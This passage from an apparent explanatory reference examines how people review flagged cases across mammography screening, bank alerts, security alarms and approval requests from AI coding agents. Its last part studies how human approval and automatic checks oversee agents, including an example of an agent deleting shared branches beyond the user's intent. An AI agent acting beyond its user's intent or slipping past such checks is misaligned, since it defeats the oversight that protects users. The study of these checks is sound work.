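However, if readers come to rely on the marks, their overall detection rate can rise even as they miss more of the cancers that the software hasn't marked. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of cancers without marks but, with them, finds 90% of marked cancers and only 60% of unmarked ones. The radiologist will find more cancers overall as long as the software marks more than two thirds of them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one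 current system gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian screening found but only 44.5% of the interval cancers. If marks follow the same pattern, they will mostly point to cancers that radiologists are already good at finding. Any harm would be among the unmarked cancers, so detecting it requires counting interval cancers.

#### How triage changes the mix

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden is the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening. It compared standard double reading with a system that used both marks and risk scores. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader.

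Sorting by software changes how common cancer is among the cases people see. If 56 of 10,000 women have a cancer that screening can find, as in Norway, the rate before sorting is one in 179. Suppose the software gives its top score to 1,000 of the women, including 93.5% of those with cancer. That group then contains about 52 cancers, or one in 19, and the other 9,000 women have about four, or one in 2,500.

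| | Women | Cancers | Readings | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 10,000 | 56 | 20,000 | 1 in 179 |
| Top score, two readers | 1,000 | 52 | 2,000 | 1 in 19 |
| Lower scores, one reader | 9,000 | 4 | 9,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The programme needs 11,000 readings instead of 20,000, which is 45% fewer and close to the reduction in MASAI. Because most cancers now get two readings and most healthy women only one, the share of readings that involve a cancer rises from 0.56% to nearly 1%. If the software mixed both groups in one list, a radiologist would see cancers almost twice as often as before. If it listed them separately, the top group would have about the same yield as a large bank's alert queue, and the low-prevalence effect should be worst in the lower group. Even a reader who missed every cancer in the lower group would miss only about 7% of the cancers that screening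 now finds, but would also lose any chance of catching future interval cancers earlier.

#### What the trials found

In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. The table compares this with three non-randomised studies: AI-STREAM, PRAIM, and a study of AI in Denmark's national programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. The Danish and German figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

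| Study | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | False positives or recalls, with AI and without | Reduction in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 6.4 and 5.0 | False positives 1.5% and 1.4% | 44% |
| PRAIM, Germany | 6.7 and 5.7 | Recalls 3.74% and 3.83% | – |
| Denmark | 8.2 and 7.0 | False positives 1.63% and 2.39% | 34% |
| AI-STREAM, Korea | 5.70 and 5.01 | No significant change in recalls | – |

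In all four studies, detection was higher with AI, and false alarms either fell or barely rose. A stricter or looser criterion alone can't produce that pattern, so radiologists and software together seem to distinguish cancer from healthy tissue better than radiologists do alone. In the studies without randomisation, differences between the women or the radiologists may explain some of the improvement.

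MASAI also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial established that AI did not make interval cancers much more common. Some news reports claimed more than this. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*, for instance, describes a 12% reduction, which could easily be due to chance.

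The same article gives the numbers behind another headline result, that screening caught 81% of cancers with AI and 74% without. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. The number of cancers that appeared later (interval cancers) was only 11 lower with AI, at 82 versus 93. Women were assigned to the two groups at random and the groups were almost equal in size, so they should have had similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Many of the extra cancers found with AI may have been slow-growing tumours that would have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Early detection may be valuable for those that would have surfaced, but it leads to unnecessary treatment for those that never would have.

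MASAI can't show how well radiologists read the low-risk group, because its overall results combine triage, marks and double reading. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* adds that the trial took place in one country with one type of machine and one AI system, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. England launched a larger trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

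Another option is to replace one of the two human readers with software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with an interval from no difference to 9% more. The review advises against averaging this result with those of MASAI and AI-STREAM because the three studies addressed different questions.

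### What a bank would have to add

Banks already use software in a similar way, but they lack the outcomes that would show whether it works. About 21% of the women recalled in the English trial had cancer, and biopsies established which ones. Banks have no comparable test for their reports. They also have no equivalent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and reveal many missed cases within a few years. English screening centres review their interval cancers every month, and their readers take a set of test cases every year. A bank could copy the test cases fairly easily, but it could review missed crimes only if the police or other banks told it about them.

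Most bank alerts also have only one reviewer unless that person escalates them. In the worked example at the start of this reference, the reviewer catches 70% of true cases and wrongly escalates 5% of innocent ones. In a queue of 1,000 flags with 40 true cases, this reviewer escalates 28 true cases and 48 innocent ones. The table shows the results if a second reviewer with the same accuracy also reads every flag and the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

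| Rule | True cases escalated | Innocent cases escalated | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 28 | 48 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, either can escalate | 36 | 94 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 31 | 7 | 2,108 |

Letting either reviewer escalate catches the most crime but almost doubles the false escalations. Adding a third reviewer catches three more crimes than the bank does now and removes most of its false escalations, but takes about twice the reading time. That is a lot of extra reading for three crimes, although the bank would recover some of the time by investigating 41 fewer innocent customers. It could also do as MASAI did and reserve the second reading for the alerts with the highest scores.

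These gains shrink if reviewers tend to miss the same cases or, as at PayPal, follow each other's decisions. English readers were supposed to work independently, but in 30 of the 46 centres the second reader could look up the first one's decision. The trial's results were the same in the 16 centres that prevented this.

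## Security alarms that are almost always false

Security analysts mostly see only the activity that an alarm has flagged, whereas radiologists read every mammogram themselves. The analysts therefore learn how often the alarm is right, and may stop taking it seriously.

These analysts work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers and network for signs of a break-in. Software raises an alert when activity matches a rule, and analysts triage the alerts, quickly deciding which ones deserve a full investigation. Ndichu and colleagues describe three tiers of staff. Tier 1 analysts make this first decision, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats.

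### What sets off the alarms

One of the few detailed counts comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts from the centre's network monitor between 2018 and 2022. They also worked out what had caused the alerts in the last 20 months of that period.

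| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Harmless activity that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Ndichu and colleagues cite the 0.01% as evidence that Axelsson's arithmetic still holds, but it is a share of alerts, and a single attack can set off many. The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101. In November 2021, an attacker got in through a badly configured database and used the server to attempt 1,069 logins elsewhere, which set off 1,069 alerts. About 6% of the centre's alerts that day concerned a real attack. In another incident, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. This set off one alert on a day with 24,921 alerts, and the team still detected it through the network monitor.

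Nine people can't read such a queue one alert at a time. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day. At one minute each, those would take 229 hours to read, but nine people working eight-hour days have only 72 hours between them.

The data don't show how often analysts overlook an attack, because they include only the successful attacks that somebody found. Undiscovered attacks may be among the unknown alerts. The network monitor led the team to seven of the 11 known attacks over the four years. Users noticed two, and the team learned of the remaining two from other sources. The monitor had given the analysts no useful alert to judge for those four.

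### Accurate alarms about harmless events

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. Five of the centres monitored other organisations' networks as a service. The title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of their centre's alarms were false positives but said "we still have to look at them". One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

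The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where no security event had occurred, from what one of them called benign triggers, which are accurate alarms about something the organisation has a good reason to allow. For example, a rule may correctly flag a computer for running an outdated version of Java, but many companies keep old versions on purpose. Other rules are crude. One customer sold drop-leaf tables or something similar, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

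Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most so-called false positives were benign triggers. This could explain why interviewees in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a major problem. They may have been thinking only of alarms that were wrong.

Many alerts in the Illinois data had harmless causes. Outside testers probing the centre's defences at its request set off 2.7 million alerts, and failures in the logging system set off another 2.6 million. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

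The yield of this queue therefore depends on what counts as a true case. It is 0.01% if only successful attacks count, 27% if failed attacks count too, and at least 76% if every alert that correctly reports the event its rule describes counts.

Analysts often can't tell that an alert is a benign trigger by examining it more closely. One interviewee's team saw a flood of unusual network traffic and could not have learned from the alert that it came from a security tool colleagues had installed without telling them.

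Some analysts know what is normal at their workplace without being able to explain it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their own network. The employees' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but they could rarely justify them correctly. If they were judging by what looked familiar, they would probably do worse on an attack that resembled routine activity.

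Analysts who work for paying customers also have a reason to escalate alarms they doubt. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts were "afraid not to raise them to the customer". Such escalation resembles defensive filing by banks and would partly offset any tendency to ignore alarms.

### Learning to distrust an alarm

In 2013, hackers stole credit-card data from the US retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the company's new $1.6 million detection software had flagged the malware, and staff in Bangalore had escalated the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. They suggest the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, though this is hard to establish afterwards.

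Distrust is a different mechanism from rarity or tiredness. People learn how often a particular alarm is right and respond to it about that often. A rest would not restore their trust, and they may trust one alarm in a queue much more than another.

In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues tested how people respond to alarms of varying reliability. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching that people also show on long watches. The rest responded to all or none.

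Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for people who have no evidence except the alarm. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 4% are true, matching is right 92% of the time and ignoring every alarm is right 96% of the time. However, matching catches 4% of the true cases and ignoring every alarm catches none. Reviewers can do much better by examining each case, so distrust of the alarms is most harmful when it stops them from doing so.

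Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (relaxing when it is silent). False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while missed events mainly weaken reliance. In this reference's opening worked example, only 3.85% of flags are true, so it would be wrong to treat every flagged customer as a criminal. But only about one in 4,900 unflagged transactions is criminal, so the bank has good reason to rely on the absence of a flag.

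A flag in that example is also much more informative than its low yield suggests, because it raises the probability of crime from 0.1% to 3.85%. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 tries to be right as often as possible. A reviewer who takes the flag into account should set the criterion at about 1.6, and will catch 27% of the crimes in the queue. An equally able reviewer with the same aim and the same queue, but who treats the flag as meaningless, will judge each case as if it came from the whole pool, set the criterion at about 3.5, and catch fewer than 1%.

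Ignoring alarms can have benefits. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a simulated flying task while watching for nearby aircraft. As the alerting system gave more false alerts, they complied with it less and did better at the flying task. An analyst who stops investigating a useless alarm may similarly have more time for the rest of the queue.

A bank could test for distrust by comparing how strictly reviewers judge alerts from different rules. Suppose 1% of one rule's alerts are true and 20% of another's. Reviewers will demand stronger evidence for the first rule's alerts if they respond to each rule's record, but will be equally strict with both if they respond only to the overall rarity of crime. Some difference in strictness would be sensible, since a rule's record is also evidence, but reviewers who closed the first rule's alerts unread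 would miss every crime it flagged.

### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers get an alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined flight tracks around 495 such alerts, of which 45% were false. The share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres, so the researchers could compare how controllers behaved where false alerts were more or less common.

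Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones, and the controllers did not respond more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference version of the study, adds that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other.

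The most likely explanation is that controllers had good evidence of their own. They were watching the aircraft on radar and often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. When an alert sounded, they could check it against the same screen. A controller who ignored a random 45% of alerts would have ignored many true ones, so the controllers were evidently telling true alerts from false ones. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less, which suggests that distrust may matter more when people can't easily check an alarm.

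These alerts were also right more than half the time, far more often than in most of the queues described so far. The study could easily have missed a small effect, because it had about 270 true alerts, or roughly 54 for each of the five centres in the conference version. If the controllers at one centre ignored one true alert in 50, the study would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding no ignored alerts there.

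Other air traffic alarms have much worse records. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts at centres handling traffic between airports. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. That rate, 99.4%, is close to the figures from security centres. Two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers had become more likely to miss them. The paper also raises the possibility that if a frequently false alert has the same sound as other alarms, controllers could come to distrust those alarms too.

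### Drug warnings that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings and went ahead with the prescription.

Those figures don't show how many of the doctors were wrong. A patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may already have arranged blood tests to watch for the interaction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 warnings should lead to a change in treatment. A perfect doctor will override the other 900. A doctor who overrides 900 at random will ignore about 90 of the 100 important warnings, but both doctors override 90% of the warnings. To tell them apart, a hospital would have to check whether the overridden warnings mattered.

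*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) tested software that used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients to find treatment decisions that were unusual for a patient's condition. A panel of 15 critical-care experts assessed 222 of the software's alerts and judged between 25% and 66% to be true, depending on the kind of alert and how unusual the decision was. The share was highest for the most unusual decisions, but a doctor who agreed with the experts would still override about a third of those alerts.

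### Alerts that reviewers abandoned

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects public health data such as hospital admissions. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group tried flagging any number far from its recent average, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Reviewers stopped using the alerts and looked through charts by hand instead, choosing what to inspect partly by what they had heard on the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

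Reviewers had too many alerts, and when the alerts turned out to be uninteresting, they could not tell whether the day was calm or someone had set the threshold badly. Suppose software checks 5 million numbers a day and flags any that is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the numbers follow a normal curve, 0.27% will be that far away by chance, which makes 13,500 alerts on a day when nothing has happened. A day with 50 real problems would have about 13,550, and reviewers who sampled a few dozen alerts would probably find none of the 50.

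The group replaced the alerts with a ranked list, with the most surprising numbers first. Reviewers can start at the top and stop when the items no longer seem worth reviewing. Something will rank first even on a calm day, but reviewers can judge from the top items whether to continue.

Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers worked 54 times as fast with the new system over a three-month trial. They registered their evaluation plan in advance, but they were testing their own system with a team of three reviewers. They also compared it with a setup where people had largely gone back to searching by hand, so the result doesn't show how much ranking would help reviewers who were still working through their alerts. The gain in speed also doesn't show what share of the real events the reviewers found.

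### Grouping, ranking and automatic triage

Security centres have tried similar remedies, such as grouping related alerts so that an analyst can judge them together. DeepCASE, a system that Ndichu and colleagues describe, learns which events usually come before an alert and groups alerts with similar histories. In a test that included real company data, it cut analysts' workload by 90.5% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. But if an analyst misjudges a group, the mistake can apply to every alert in it.

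Grouping alerts can also discard evidence. The Illinois centre's monitor combined all the alerts from one attacker's scan into a single summary and left out the list of computers scanned, so Yang and colleagues could initially identify the target for only 52% of the alerts. They identified more targets from connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years.

A second approach is to rank alerts, but a sophisticated model does not always do this better than a simple rule. *CT0* (2026) tested a model built for security work on 1.6 million alerts, combined into 47,064 groups. With time to review about a quarter of the groups, analysts following the model's ranking would have seen 6.0% of those linked to attacks, far fewer than the roughly 26% they would have seen by choosing groups at random. Ranking by the number of alerts alone would have shown them 42.4%. The model's only inputs were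 the type of alert and a rough count. Ranking by number may also have done well because scanning and password guessing set off many alerts, so it could miss an attacker who sets off few.

The newest approach has a language model investigate each alert by searching the logs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of doing this on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack. The five missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. They often closed an alert because a search returned nothing, even though they may have searched in the wrong place. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one of the five, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

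The researchers then built a system in which one model proposes a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first model's reasoning, and a third decides. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. This was a large improvement on the same test, but the test was unusually easy because two rules about failed web requests accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. An analyst who knew this could have beaten the new system by escalating every alert from those two rules and ignoring the rest. That shortcut would be less reliable on a real network, where failed web requests are often harmless.

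Another system, described in *SIR-Bench* (2026), missed 14 of 475 true cases and wrongly escalated 85 of 319 false ones. For comparison, *SIR-Bench* reports that human analysts typically catch 85% to 90% of true cases, but those figures come from general operational data, not the same alerts.

Both test sets had far more true cases than a normal queue does. The table shows what share of escalated alerts would be true if each system kept the same hit rate and false-positive rate in other queues.

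| Share of true alerts in the queue | System by Tsegai and colleagues | System in *SIR-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| As in its own test (18% and 60%) | 95% | 84% |
| 1% | 45% | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |

Either system could still save analysts a lot of work. In a queue of 10,000 alerts with 100 true ones, the system in *SIR-Bench* would pass on about 97 true alerts and 2,640 false ones, leaving analysts 73% fewer alerts to read. Almost all of those alerts would still be false, and analysts would never see the three true alerts the system closed.

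Ndichu and colleagues examined 87 core studies and found that only a few tested a tool in working security centres. In one, a system cut false positives by 53%, but some of the survey team had built it, and nobody tracked its performance over time. *CORTEX* (2025) mentions AACT, which learns from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts automatically. Like the bank models trained on past investigations, it can also learn the analysts' mistakes.

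Companies make larger claims. *CORTEX* notes that sellers of AI analysts advertise complete investigations and large gains in speed. Microsoft has at least run a randomised trial of its security assistant, in which 149 novices worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with it. But Microsoft was evaluating its own product, the participants knew whether they had the assistant, and no outside group has repeated the trial. Singh and colleagues followed 45 analysts at one centre for ten months and found that the analysts mostly used a language model to understand commands and edit text, and seldom to decide what to do about an alert.

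*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats the criticism that all these tools are "end of pipe" solutions, which sort bad alerts instead of preventing them. At the Illinois centre, the outside testers alone caused nearly a fifth of the alerts during the last 20 months, and the researchers could recognise them by their known addresses. Suppressing alerts from those addresses would have removed 2.7 million items from the queue without any AI, but an attacker who took over a tester's computer could then have scanned the network without setting off an alarm.

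## Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, such as editing files or running commands. Before some actions, it asks the user for permission. These requests are a kind of flag, and most of them concern harmless actions, just as most alerts in a security centre are false. But reviewing alerts is a security analyst's job, while the person answering an agent's requests is usually trying to get something else done, and the agent waits until they answer.

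Developers differ in when their agents must ask for approval. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every file change and every command. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. It can be set to ask before it leaves the sandbox, uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project's code. The agent lists the branches on a shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern and tries to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The command is ordinary, and whether it is dangerous depends on what the user meant, which the user knows better than an outside reviewer.

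### How often users approve

In that post, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate can't establish whether reviewers are refusing the dangerous requests. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, refusing all five instead of approving them lowers the rate by only half a percentage point. Doctors' override rates for drug warnings have the same limitation.

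OpenAI tested an automatic reviewer, which can't get bored, on requests that users had approved in a sample of the company's own Codex sessions, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the requests are that harmless, a careful person would approve nearly all of them too.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Users may read plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject one, because a safe plan can still differ from what they want.

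Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped answering requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. Some experienced users may be interrupting the agent when needed instead of reviewing each request. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt more often during complex tasks, although The Decoder describes the difference as small.

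### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Planted cases are a better test of attention. Anthropic used them in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

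Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking fastest from the start. The refusal rate may also have fallen because testers learned that requests are nearly always harmless.

The low starting figure is more striking than the fall. Real users might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published while making the automatic check the default for many customers. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in the study, so readers can't tell whether the figures reflect skill or caution.

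The testers would have added little to the automatic check. They refused six of the 116 commands it let through (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. People also found it harder to recognise the commands that the check missed, just as two radiologists may overlook the same cancer.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These figures don't give the rate of harm among all sessions, and Anthropic did not assign users to either mode at random.

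### Turan's capacity model

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out what would follow if a reviewer became less reliable after a certain number of requests. In this model, software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a person. The person's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action after reviewing ℓ requests:

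r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 50th request. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per request, to 80% at the 60th and 50% at the 75th. From the 90th request on, it stays at 20%.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. In the model, these 83 count as dangerous.

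| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 50, the best policy sends 90 of the 125 actions to the reviewer and lets the 35 with the lowest scores run. Some of those 35 are dangerous, but the reviewer makes so many fewer mistakes on the other 90 that the total falls from 39% to 22%. If the reviewer were perfect, it would be best to send almost everything under Turan's weighting, which treats letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary request.

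Turan assumed the decline rather than measuring it in people. A best share below 100% follows from the slope, floor and shape chosen for the curve, as Turan acknowledges. The model therefore shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but it is not evidence that they do. Other work has found that people's performance can decline over time, but not that it follows this formula.

Some other assumptions are also doubtful. The reviewer is assumed to start out perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in six even early in a session. The reviewer also never recovers, so breaks have no effect. Two thirds of the actions are dangerous, unlike in a queue where almost every flag is false. The formula also ignores how rare dangerous actions are, which can matter more than session length.

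The labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. A different person labelling the same actions could therefore get quite different percentages.

Turan excludes banking fraud from the argument because a company eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent, so it can measure whether people or software predict fraud better. That is reasonable for card fraud, but banks get little feedback on money-laundering alerts, so those seem closer to the cases Turan had in mind.

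### One dangerous action among 200 requests

A smaller example shows when a filter helps. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in one session, and one of them, equally likely to come at any point, is dangerous. The reviewer follows Turan's formula with a capacity of 50. The chances of catching the dangerous request at each position add up to 50 for the first 50 positions, 23.6 for the next 40 and 22 for the last 110. The overall chance of catching it is therefore 95.6 / 200, or about 48%.

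Adding a filter that lets half of the actions run without approval would leave the reviewer with 100 requests. If the filter has a 10% chance of wrongly letting the dangerous action run, that action has a 90% chance of reaching the reviewer. The reviewer catches 75.6% of the dangerous actions that reach them, so the overall chance of catching the dangerous action is 68%.

The answer reverses if the reviewer doesn't tire or the filter is poor:

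| Arrangement | Requests reviewed | Caught if the reviewer tires | Caught if the reviewer stays perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 48% | 100% |
| Filter that loses 10% of dangerous actions | 100 | 68% | 90% |
| Filter that loses 40% | 100 | 45% | 60% |
| Filter that chooses at random | 100 | 38% | 50% |

With these numbers, the filter helps a tiring reviewer only if it lets through less than about 37% of dangerous actions. Shortening the queue at random never helps in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action that the filter would have let through. In sessions of fewer than 78 requests, even the filter that lets through only 10% does more harm than good. Anyone who shortens a queue therefore needs to know how much the filter misses. U.S. Bank measured what its alert caps missed and then ignored the results.

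Anthropic's automatic check shows how much the choice of filter could matter. Its fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions. Together, the two stages block only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% is based on just 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

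Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a person reviews whatever the software flags. The first stage alone would produce about 858 requests, including 9.3 dangerous actions on average. Under Turan's formula, the reviewer would catch about 2.5 of them. Both stages together would produce 48 requests, few enough for the reviewer to catch all 8.3 dangerous actions among them. A perfect reviewer who never tired would catch more with the first stage alone. In Anthropic's actual system, a blocked action normally goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to proceed. Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

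The filter looks much less useful in light of the results of Anthropic's experiment. If a reviewer caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, they would catch 8% across 200 requests. Halving the number of requests with the filter that loses 10% of dangerous actions would raise the overall catch rate to only about 10%. A reviewer who misses most dangerous actions from the start needs clearer requests or an automatic check more than a shorter queue.

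### Software that decides who reviews what

Some researchers have designed software that accounts for people's limits when it assigns work. In this field, called learning to defer, a system estimates whether software or a person is more likely to be right about each case and assigns the case accordingly.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) designed DeCCaF, a system that assigns cases to analysts, and tested it on fraud review. DeCCaF gives each analyst a fixed number of cases per batch, which keeps it from sending every case to the best analyst. Within those limits, it looks for the assignment that should produce the least costly errors.

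The researchers tested DeCCaF on artificial applications for bank accounts, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. In three of the six settings, an alert model reduced the applications to a queue in which about 11% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and a software model then divided the queue between them. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but in one setting it did no better than assigning cases at random. The analysts' accuracy depended on the case and not on how many they had already reviewed, so the limits on their workloads represent working hours rather than tiredness.

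Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, added tiredness. Their system, FALCON, counts how many cases a person has reviewed and takes that into account when it assigns the next one. The person's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

w(n) = B + (P − B) / [1 + e^(k(n − m))]

Here n is the number of cases reviewed, P the peak accuracy, B the lowest accuracy, m the number of cases after which half the decline has happened, and k the steepness of the decline. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy peaks at 100% and can fall to 70%, with k at 0.1. In a session of 100 cases, accuracy would be about 85% after 38 cases and 73% after 60.

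FALCON outperformed earlier methods on four collections of images. On slides of colon tissue, for example, it averaged 84.1% accuracy across different ways of dividing the work, compared with 83.2% for the best alternative. But when the simulated people hardly tired, dividing the work had no clear advantage over leaving it all to people or all to software. As in the example with 200 requests, the benefit depends on how much the researchers assume people's performance declines.

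The evidence for that decline is weak. The researchers simulated the people in these experiments, using curves drawn at random from ranges they had set. For the shape of the decline, they cite a paper on subjective mental workload, which is about how hard work feels rather than how accurate it is. The simulated people also made mistakes at random, so a difficult image was no harder for them than an easy one.

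The researchers made one comparison with real reviewers, using a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which, by their account, the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They gave their simulated reviewers of colon slides the same decline, and FALCON again did best. But the much larger English study found no reliable fall in detection over as many as 200 mammograms. A system built on the 1997 figures might have taken cases away from the readers in the English study while they were still performing well.
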